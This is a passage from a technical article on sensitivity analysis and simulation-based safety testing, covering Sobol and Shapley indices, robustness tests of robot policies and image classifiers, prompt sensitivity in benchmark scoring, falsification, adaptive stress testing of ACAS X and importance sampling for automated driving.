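| Morris | 44 | Input 6 matters most; 3 and 7 also matter |
| Average squared derivatives | 200 | Inputs 4 and 8 contribute nothing; upper limit of 1.6 on the total index of input 6 |
| Sobol indices from an emulator | 1,000 | Input 6 alone explains about 70% of the variance, 3 about 10% and 7 about 5% |
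| Sobol indices from the model itself | 2,000,000 | Matches the emulator |

Even 25 runs were enough to identify the three important inputs, though this was a fairly easy case because one input dominated. The limit of 1.6 is not useful because a total index cannot exceed 1. The emulator's main advantage was its accurate percentages. The best direct method, which used no emulator, was unreliable at 1,000 runs and outperformed the emulator only after tens of thousands.

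An emulator can reproduce only the behaviour that appears in the runs used to fit it. A thousand runs of the stopping-distance simulation would include 0.1 brake faults on average, so an emulator fitted to them would probably not represent the fault at all. Newer emulators such as *Structured Neural Chaos* also depend on the runs available for fitting.

### The ranges are a choice

A sensitivity index depends on both the model and the ranges and probabilities the analyst chose. In the product example, suppose X₂ runs from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1. The formula and the width of the range stay the same, but S₁ rises from 0 to 0.75 and T₂ falls from 1 to 0.25. An analyst who had thought the two inputs equally important would now put most of the effort into X₁.

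The usual response is to repeat the analysis with other ranges. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes a proposal for a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", which draws the ranges at random from those in the published literature. Too little had been published on the three simulators in that comparison to do this, so specialists chose the ranges by judgement.

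Repeating the whole analysis with different input probabilities requires many more model runs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, avoid this by reusing the existing runs. Their method divides the input space into boxes and searches for the modest changes in the boxes' probabilities that would alter an index most. It then recalculates the indices by reweighting the runs in each box. If the ranking stays the same, it does not depend on the exact probabilities. But reweighting cannot show what happens outside the original ranges, where there are no runs, so it will not reveal that an analyst has set the range for an input such as friction too narrow.

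### Inputs that vary together

Dividing the variance into separate parts also requires independent inputs. Real conditions often vary together, as when cold weather brings both icy roads and weak batteries. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, illustrate the problem with Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs have the same variance. If the inputs are independent, each has a total index of 0.5. If they are perfectly correlated, both total indices are zero, because anyone who knows one input already knows the other. The zeros correctly measure what each input adds once the other is known, but an analyst who dropped both inputs because of them would ignore everything that determines Y.

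*Shapley effects*, which come from game theory, always add up to 1. An input's Shapley effect is the share of the variance it explains when we learn the inputs one after another, averaged over all possible orders. In Cho and Joseph's example it is 0.5 for each input, with or without the correlation. It is also 0.5 for each input in the product example, where the first input learned explains nothing and the second explains everything.

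The drawback is that Shapley effects can give credit to an input that has no effect of its own. Suppose Y equals X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. X₂ explains 81 percent of the variance in Y if we learn it before X₁, and none if we learn it after. Its Shapley effect is the average of these, 0.405, although changing X₂ would not change Y. This is reasonable for choosing a sensor to predict Y, but misleading for choosing a part to replace.

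The *proportional marginal effect*, a newer measure, is zero for X₂ in this case. In another of Cho and Joseph's examples, an input has a coefficient of only 0.001 but a correlation of 0.9 with an important input. Its Shapley effect is 0.20, and its proportional marginal effect is less than one millionth. Calculating the measure requires comparing every subset of inputs, about a million for twenty inputs. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the inputs that matter and compare only the subsets of those, of which there are 32 if five inputs remain.

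### When the variance hides a disaster

In the stopping-distance example, the brake fault accounts for 0.3 percent of the variance, but it may be the only thing that matters for safety. Suppose the vehicle hits something if it needs more than 55 metres to stop. It never needs more than 50 without the fault and always needs at least 60 with it, so the fault causes every collision.

One remedy is the *delta index*, which measures how much the whole distribution of results, rather than just its variance, changes on average when the analyst fixes one input. On Francom and Nachtsheim's model, it ranked input 7 second in importance, ahead of input 3. But the index still averages over all outcomes, so an event that happens once in 10,000 trips has little influence on it.

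A more direct remedy is to change the output to one that is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes indices for this kind of output. For collisions, the fault then has an index of 1 and the road an index of 0. The total index is especially important here because many failures happen only when several conditions occur together. If a system fails only when two independent conditions occur together, and each has a probability of 1 percent, then each has a first-order index of about 0.01 and a total index of about 0.99.

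Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many runs. According to Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10 percent takes 10ʳ⁺² ordinary runs, which is a million for the brake fault. In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025), a study of power grids, ordinary sampling found an average of only 1.6 unstable cases in 3,700 runs. A method that moves towards failure in stages found enough unstable cases to identify the likely main cause, a load in the bottom 4 percent of its distribution.

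Once there is a collection of failures, a second formula for the first-order index needs only those and the failure probability p:

Sᵢ = p/(1 − p) × Var(probability of Xᵢ among failures / usual probability of Xᵢ).

The brake fault is present in every collision but in only one trip in 10,000, so its ratio is 10,000. The ratio for working brakes is 0. The variance of this ratio over all trips is 9,999, and multiplying it by p/(1 − p), which is 1/9,999, gives an index of 1. The road's grip has the same distribution in collisions as on other trips, so its ratio is 1 everywhere and its index is 0. Monteiro and colleagues use the same idea to estimate Shapley effects for failures with more than ten correlated inputs, and get error bounds from the same failures without running the model again.

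These indices still require the analyst to include the fault as an input and assign it roughly the right probability. They rank causes but do not prove that any input is safe.

### Working from existing data

Often the analyst has only records and cannot rerun the system with chosen inputs. The sampling scheme needs pairs of runs with exactly the same value of one input, which records seldom contain. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, review methods that use near matches instead. For example, sorting the records by Xᵢ puts cases with almost the same Xᵢ next to each other, and comparing neighbours gives an estimate of the first-order index. The same records can be used for every input. Costa and colleagues' own method is for data that arrive too fast to store. It updates all the index estimates after each new pair of runs,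 but those pairs must still come from the sampling scheme.

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) trains a machine learning model on part of the records and analyses that model. To estimate the first-order index of Xᵢ, the method sets Xᵢ to one value in every remaining record, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for a series of values. The estimate is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of the predictions. Vannucci proves that it converges to the correct value as the data grow, provided that the learned model also converges to the correct function and the inputs are independent. A second index measures how much worse the predictions become when Xᵢ is unavailable.

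Independence is a strong assumption for data that did not come from a designed experiment. If two inputs nearly always rise together, setting one high and the other low creates a case outside the model's training data, so no data supports the prediction there. In logs from a robot with a fixed controller, the state and the control can be perfectly correlated. Each then has a total index of zero for the next state. Shapley effects would divide the credit between them, but nothing in the logs would justify the division.

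## Which changes degrade a trained model

Anyone who can run a trained model can set its conditions directly instead of relying on records. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, robot policies and language models, and have also varied the settings of the training process. Most changed one condition at a time, so they measured the effect of each change when other conditions were normal. A few also measured combinations of changes.

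### Image classifiers

In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) treated alterations to the image as the inputs, because a photograph has too many pixels for each one to be a useful input. They made 1,000 versions of one photograph of an aluminium weld, randomly varying its brightness, rotation and tilt together. Brightness ranged from black to twice the original, rotation went up to 30° either way and tilt up to 20°. For each version, they recorded the probability that a neural network gave to a class of weld. They then fitted a polynomial emulator and used it to calculate Sobol indices.

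Their second case was a classifier that BMW uses in its factories to check the emblems on cars. Here they changed the real conditions, taking 100 photographs with the emblem turned to any angle under a lamp of up to 7,000 lux.

| Share of the variance | Weld | Emblem |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness alone | 17% | 23% |
| Rotation alone | 11% | 37% |
| Tilt alone | 37% | not varied |
| Combinations | 35% | 40% |

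For the emblem, the combination of light and angle accounts for more variance than either does alone, and one-at-a-time tests would miss it.

The percentages are rough. The weld figures describe a single photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether other images would give similar ones. The emblem emulator had a relative error of 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the weld emulator. The emblem's rotation range includes upside-down emblems, which may never occur on a production line. A narrower range would probably reduce the share due to rotation. In both cases the output is the network's confidence, which can vary widely without changing the label.

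The standard sampling scheme is impractical for models with very many inputs. With 10,000 inputs and N = 1,000, it takes ten million runs. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, developed an alternative at Sandia National Laboratories for neural networks with this many inputs. It uses the same random runs for every input. The program divides each input's range into bins, calculates the variance of the output within each bin and averages these variances. If the average is much lower than the output's overall variance, the input matters. The program updates these figures as the runs arrive, so it doesn't have to hold all the data in memory.

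With ten bins and 1,000 runs, the estimated first-order index of an irrelevant input is typically off by about 0.004. Over 10,000 such inputs, the positive errors alone add up to about 17, although true first-order indices cannot add up to more than 1. Portone and colleagues therefore discard indices too small to distinguish from noise. They estimate only first-order indices because total indices need far more data, so their method can miss an input that acts only in combination with others.

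### Robot policies, one factor at a time

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models succeed more than 95 percent of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO while changing one of seven factors at a time, and generated 2,000 altered tasks for each factor. The table shows success rates for two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and the average loss in success rate across all ten.

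| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | |
| Position and angle of the outside camera | 60% | 16% | 62 points |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37% | 7% | 60 points |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 77% | 79% | 40 points |
| Extra objects, or the target in a new place | 77% | 70% | 30 points |
| Light | 86% | 80% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 25 points |
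| Background textures | 92% | 79% | 23 points |

The order depends on how large each change was. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but they moved the camera around the scene by 15° to 75° and up to twice as far away. A smaller range would have made the camera look less important. The average also gives extra weight to one design, because four of the ten models are OpenVLA-OFT or close variants of it.

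The low sensitivity to wording was a bad sign, because the model was largely ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object. A policy that ignores an input has a sensitivity index of zero for it, so a low index is good only for inputs the policy should ignore, such as a distracting background.

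Training data explains much of the pattern. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, noise, backgrounds, objects and wording. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 percent. With an altered starting pose, a change the new data did not include, the rate rose only from 22 to 30 percent.

Policies from 2026 still have weak points, though not always the same ones. The LIBERO-Plus tasks are now a standard test. Fei and colleagues removed the ones that most models solved. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 scored 97 percent on LIBERO and 80 percent on LIBERO-Plus. Its lowest LIBERO-Plus scores were 61 percent with altered starting poses and 66 percent with moved cameras, but it scored 95 percent under altered light. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 96 percent with new starting poses,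 but only 61 percent with moved cameras and 58 percent with rearranged objects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose success rate fell by less than two points with changes in light, background or noise, but from 89 to 10 percent when the camera was moved.

These tests alter the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) alters it partway through the task. Each of its 8,000 cases has two runs with identical actions until the gripper approaches an object. One run then continues undisturbed, while a single change occurs in the other. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11 to 26 points. The current model π0.5 fell from 80 to 66 percent.

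Moving the target or its destination lowered the policies' success rates by 21 to 52 percentage points, and shifting the camera or adding sensor noise lowered them by 13 to 50. Changes in light, decoration and clutter lowered them by 1 to 16 points, and a new obstacle by 2 to 8. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the policies look at the scene more often did not eliminate these losses. SmolVLA had the smallest overall loss, 11 points, but it succeeded in only 26 percent of undisturbed runs and lost more than half of those successes. Measuring loss in percentage points can therefore make a weak policy look robust.

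The size of a change mattered as well as its type. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of each event, and π0.5's success after a camera shift differed by 36 points between the two versions.

Many robots have one camera outside and another on the wrist, and the effect of a camera change depends on which one it affects. Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera. *RoboLab* (2026) moved both and found that policies usually succeeded only when the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position, but tolerated larger shifts of the outside camera. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), covering the outside camera reduced π0.5's success to 20 percent, and covering the wrist camera reduced it to 2 percent. Wrist cameras also help to explain the weak effect of light, since OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have only the outside view, lost 50 to 72 points when Fei and colleagues changed the light.

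In tests on real robots, the condition the experimenter sets may not reach the policy. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a small robot arm in a room dimmed to about one eleventh of its normal light. The cameras compensated, so the images were barely darker. Good results in such a test show that the camera and policy together can cope with a dim room, but they give little evidence about how the policy handles dark images.

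### Changes in combination

Fei and colleagues also applied six of their factors in pairs, testing only OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. If its normal success rate is 97 percent, new backgrounds alone lowered success by 11 percentage points and image noise alone lowered it by 26. Together they lowered it by 46 points, 9 more than the sum of the separate drops.

Whether a pair of changes does more harm than expected can depend on whether the prediction adds the losses or multiplies the fractions of successes that remain. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by 40 points, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 58. Adding these losses predicts almost no successes with both changes, so the actual rate of 19 percent is better than expected. By the other method, the camera alone left 59 percent of the successes intact and the pose alone left 40 percent, so 23 percent of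 the runs should have succeeded if the two acted independently, and 19 percent is slightly worse than expected. Fei and colleagues used the second method and found that every pair did worse than independence predicts, significantly so for 12 of the 15 pairs.

Statistically significant interactions can still be small. If the starting pose and the camera are each altered in half of all episodes, the pose accounts for 70 percent of the variance in success between the four conditions, the camera for 27 percent and their interaction for 3 percent. For backgrounds and noise, the interaction accounts for about 2 percent. Testing one factor at a time would have identified the more important factor in both pairs, but it would have overestimated how well the robot copes with new backgrounds and noise together.

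Tests with other robots give mixed results on whether the effects of combined changes add up. In *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), two kinds of shift lowered the average scores of three policies on real robots by 6 and 14 points separately and by 19 points together, close to the sum. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a robot arm succeeded less than 10 percent of the time at the lowest friction and more than 70 percent at the highest. Low friction combined with a heavy object was worse than expected from their separate effects.

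The other robot results above come from single changes. Zhang and colleagues' cases are a partial exception. Many of their scenes already differed from normal before the event, so the researchers measured each change from many starting points, much as Morris's method does. Even Fei and colleagues tested no combinations larger than pairs, although seven factors also form 99 groups of three or more.

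### Prompts and scoring

A language model's *prompt* is the instructions and question it is given. In 2024 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that changing a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing or punctuation, can strongly affect a model's measured accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in twelve templates, then scored the answers in two ways.

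The usual automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without looking at what it would write. By this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, on one set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the correctness of its written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of models also became much more consistent across templates. For mathematics problems, where the automatic scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, its results agreed with those of the judging model.

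Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27 percent, correctness changed with the template, and this share was 48 percent for a set of difficult science questions. Average accuracy stays steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Prompt sensitivity is therefore mostly an artefact when comparing average scores, but the template can still change whether a model answers a single hard question correctly.

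The remedy adds a second model, which has its own sensitivities. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests language models as judges of AI agents that use software tools. For one judge, Qwen3-32B, replacing a detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is, shifted agreement by at most 0.6 points. With another judge and another agent model, the effect of the format differed in size and, on hard queries, even in direction.

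*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 8.7 percent of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2 percent, and their interaction for 5.6 percent. Comparing strategies with a single judge would therefore reveal little about which strategy suits other judges. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), by contrast, the choice between three prompting styles accounted for little variance compared with other sources, even with its interactions included.

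Averaging over several prompts reduces the error that comes from wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging does not reduce the error from choices that stay fixed, such as the model or the temperature, so a tester has to vary those separately.

The wording of instructions can also affect how well a robot performs. In *MolmoSpaces*, π0 came within 1 point of π0.5 when the instructions used phrases common in the training data, but the gap was 14 points with other phrasing.

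### The settings used in training

*Hyperparameters* are settings that designers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures how much a learning algorithm depends on them. It defines sensitivity as the algorithm's average score when each task has its own best settings, minus the best average score that one shared combination of settings achieves across all tasks. If separate tuning gives 0.9 on each of two tasks, while the best shared settings give 0.9 and 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

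The study applied this measure to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and six variants of it. It tested all 625 combinations of four hyperparameters with five values each, running every combination 200 times on each of five simulated movement tasks. Three of the variants rescale the learning signal, which is supposed to make tuning easier. All three improved the best scores but made PPO more sensitive to its settings. Because the grid includes every combination, the results take interactions between hyperparameters into account, but the sensitivity measure does not separate them out.

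*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. Changing the settings made more difference than changing the random seed in 92 percent of the combinations of algorithm and data set. One to three settings usually mattered most, but these often differed between tasks. Using typical values from successful runs on other tasks as defaults still raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.70, compared with 0.93 after full tuning.

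Omi and colleagues ranked the settings by their correlation with the score, one setting at a time. This method ignores interactions between settings and can miss a setting that works best in the middle of its range. If the score rises to the midpoint and falls symmetrically after it, the correlation is zero even if the setting strongly affects the score. Learning rates often behave roughly this way.

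Some later work has looked for interactions between training settings. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), policies trained with a high learning rate and a low discount factor transferred well to new conditions, while those trained with a low learning rate and a high discount factor transferred very badly. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in 9 of 18 tasks, changing a single setting improved performance more than switching algorithms did.

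Changing a single setting can also break reinforcement learning for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, gives a safe learning rate of 0.0000005 to 0.000001 for a model with 14 billion parameters, and warns that 0.00001 makes small models collapse at about step 30. Another setting, the clip, limits how far one update can move the model. The guide recommends a clip of about 0.2 for the algorithm GRPO and about 0.0003 for the related GSPO, where 0.2 breaks training at once. It also advises changing one setting per run, which makes faults easier to trace. But an engineer who switched from GRPO to GSPO and left the clip at 0.2 could wrongly conclude that GSPO doesn't work.

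### A test plan for seven factors

Suppose an engineer wants to know what to fix before installing a trained robot arm that puts named objects in a basket. The plan below varies seven factors in simulation. Most of the ranges are adapted from Fei and colleagues, but the range for the camera is much narrower because someone would notice if a mounted camera were knocked 75° out of place.

| Factor | Range | Decision if the index is high |
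|---|---|---|
| Angle of the outside camera | Up to 10° off | Buy a rigid mount, or train with varied views |
| Starting pose of the arm | Joints up to 0.5 radians off | Return the arm to a fixed pose before each task |
| Position of the object | Up to 10 cm off | Add a tray that holds objects in place, or record more demonstrations |
| Image brightness | 50 to 150% of normal | Install fixed lighting |
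| Motion blur | None to moderate | Slow the arm down, or buy a faster camera |
| Background | Any of 950 textures | Put up a plain screen |
| Instruction | Original or one of three kinds of rewording | Offer a menu of fixed commands |

The output is 1 if the object ends up in the basket and 0 if it doesn't. With N = 1,000, the standard scheme takes 1,000 × (7 + 2) = 9,000 episodes. At a minute each, that is 150 hours on one simulator or three hours on fifty. Each row of table A needs to share a random seed with its seven copies, because otherwise chance differences between runs would count towards every factor's total index. The rows of table B have their own seeds.

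When the output is success or failure, a factor's total index is the fraction of paired episodes in which changing only that factor changes the outcome, divided by twice the outcome's variance. Suppose 60 percent of episodes succeed, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If changing only the object's position changes the outcome in 144 of 1,000 pairs, the total index for position is 0.144/(2 × 0.24) = 0.30, give or take 0.05.

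The first-order index then helps the engineer choose a remedy. If it is also close to 0.30, position matters by itself, and buying the tray makes sense. If it is only 0.10, most of the effect depends on other conditions, perhaps because the robot misses displaced objects only in poor light. The engineer should then identify those conditions before buying the tray. First-order estimates are less precise here, with an error of about 0.06, so if the estimate is smaller than that, the true index could be zero.

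If changing the background never alters the outcome in 1,000 pairs, the background's total index is almost certainly below 0.01, and the engineer can leave it out of later tests. If the instruction has a low index, the engineer should also ask for a different object in the same scene a few hundred times, to check that the robot uses the instruction at all.

An index does not show which values of a factor cause the failures. To find them, the engineer can plot the success rate against each factor, using the 2,000 episodes from tables A and B.

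Morris's method with ten paths would take only 80 episodes, but it works poorly when the output is only success or failure. A factor that changes the outcome in 14 percent of pairs would appear to have no effect about one time in five. Measuring the object's final distance from the basket would provide more information per episode.

Even the full plan, like the stopping-distance analysis, can miss a rare but dangerous combination of conditions, so the engineer would have to search for one deliberately.

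## Searching simulations for failures

The 9,000 episodes planned for the robot arm have at most a 9 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

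Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. At a minute per test, that would take one computer 5.7 years. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4.7 million. These numbers assume that the tests represent the conditions the system will meet and that the software stays the same, so testing has to start over after every update.

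The largest nonlinear plant described so far with a learned controller proven stable has ten states. For larger systems, engineers search a simulator for failures instead. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. (A *cyber-physical system* is a machine under software control, such as a car or an aircraft.) The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings methods like these together in one framework. Many of these methods treat the system as a black box, so the engineer only needs to run it.

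### Turning a requirement into a number

If a simulator reports only "pass" or "fail", a search has no guidance until it finds a failure by chance. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for requirements that involve time, solves this by giving each run a score. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size is the margin by which the run passed or failed.

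Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 m away from people, and its distances during a run are 5, 3.1 and 2.4 m. The margins are 3, 1.1 and 0.4 m. The word "always" takes the lowest, so the score is 0.4 m. If the last distance had been 1.7 m, the score would have been −0.3 m. The other rules are similar:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance above 2 m | Distance minus 2 |
| Not A | Minus the score of A |
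| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| Always A | The lowest score of A during the period |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A during the period |
| A until B | For each time allowed for B, the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score up to then; the highest of these |

Suppose the robot must also come within 0.5 m of its goal in the first ten seconds, and its closest approach is 0.2 m. This requirement scores 0.3 m, so the two together score 0.3 m.

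The rule for "and" takes the smallest margin, which causes trouble when the margins have different units. Suppose a robot stays 0.4 m outside the minimum distance from people and 0.3 m/s under its speed limit. The run scores 0.3, and a search would favor runs where the robot goes faster. If the engineer measures speed in km/h, the speed margin becomes 1.08 and the score becomes 0.4, so the search would favor runs where the robot gets closer to people. Changing the units never turns a pass into a failure, but it can change which failures a search finds, so the engineer has to scale the margins sensibly.

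### Driving the score below zero

*Falsification* is a search for conditions that make the score negative. Test problems in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) include adaptive cruise control and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a simpler case, a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each test sets ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, each evenly spaced over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the throttle starts closing at 16.7 seconds, and the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, for a score of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.2, so this test is a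 counterexample.

Falsification is usually harder than this because the score has kinks wherever a different moment becomes the worst one, and it can have many local minima where a search gets stuck. Most tools therefore use methods that need only the scores of earlier runs. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to those scores and uses it to choose the next test.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model for this search. After each simulation, its prompt lists the inputs tried so far, their scores, the resulting signals and the moment that determined the score. The prompt also includes the names of the signals, which a numerical optimiser cannot use. On 14 of 21 requirements from a standard competition, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools. On six requirements, it typically found a counterexample on the first attempt,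 before any scores were available. Signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" can help it predict which inputs will make a car go too fast. This advantage may be smaller for failures with less obvious causes. The competition problems are also public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

### The most likely path to a failure

A powerful enough search can nearly always find a failure. For instance, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for the system under test to react, but such a crash reveals little about the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

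Their method trains a reinforcement learning agent to control the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each step, the agent's reward is log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s. At the end of the run, the agent receives a large bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total reward.

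Suppose an aircraft can crash after either one gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or four successive gusts with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The natural logarithm of the probability is −6.9 for the single gust, and the logarithms for the four gusts add up to −9.2, so the agent should learn to use the single gust.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototypes were compiled programs whose internal state was hidden, so the agent controlled the simulator through its random seeds. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight,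 so the search can return to a promising moment and try something different from there.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then looked for the pilots' worst manoeuvres, so the 18 percent is not an accident rate. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

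Several failures involved delay. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds to later ones. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so the pilot who had been above the other began the climb from below it. In a test of TCAS, two aircraft crossed three times because each correction took effect after they had swapped places. The car that corrected its speed using old readings overshot for the same reason.

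In tests with three aircraft, the search found a different problem. Aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it, but in some encounters all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

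Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent for making only one of them fail. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed on 28 paths from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed on 39 paths from 22. Much larger random simulations also favored ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 percent. However, the path counts do not measure the difference in risk, because many paths are variations on the same encounter.

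Later studies changed the search algorithm and the system under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used for ACAS X and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) looked for inconsistencies in the paths that an aircraft's computer predicts. Its search found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods.

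### Estimating the failure rate

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk, because many less likely paths can add up to more. *Importance sampling* estimates the total by making dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then correcting for the change. If conditions x have probability P(x) in normal use and Q(x) in the tests, then

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the runs that failed,

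where N is the number of runs, including those without a failure.

In the stopping-distance example, a brake fault occurs on one trip in 10,000 and always causes a collision. Suppose the engineer simulates the fault in half of all runs. Each collision then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a collision. If 500 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000. The typical error is about 3 percent of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to match that accuracy.

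The difficulty is choosing Q. The *cross-entropy method* starts with a batch of ordinary runs, keeps those with the lowest scores, shifts Q towards the conditions in those runs, and repeats. This works well if the runs that come close to failure resemble the ones that fail.

A poor choice of Q can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose burst tyres cause as many collisions as the brake fault, but the engineer's Q makes them a hundred times rarer than in normal use. Only about one in every thousand batches of 1,000 runs would then include a burst tyre. Nearly every batch would miss these collisions and so estimate half the true failure rate, with a small apparent error.

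Engineers applied importance sampling to automated driving in 2023. They trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car under test. Most simulated drivers behaved like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network made one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

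| Setting | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the simulated highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 310 drives in the altered traffic. In the track tests, a real Lincoln MKZ drove among virtual vehicles, so its crashes caused no damage. Reaching the same precision with natural traffic would have required 25 million track tests.

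The engineers also found that a poor Q made the tests underestimate the real crash rate. This happened when the network learned from traffic it was controlling, even though the crash rate rose during training, which seemed like progress. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

The 30 percent covers only the error from running a limited number of tests. If the recorded traffic does not represent the roads where the car will drive, or people drive differently around an automated car, the estimate can be wrong by much more.

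### The smallest change that breaks a controller

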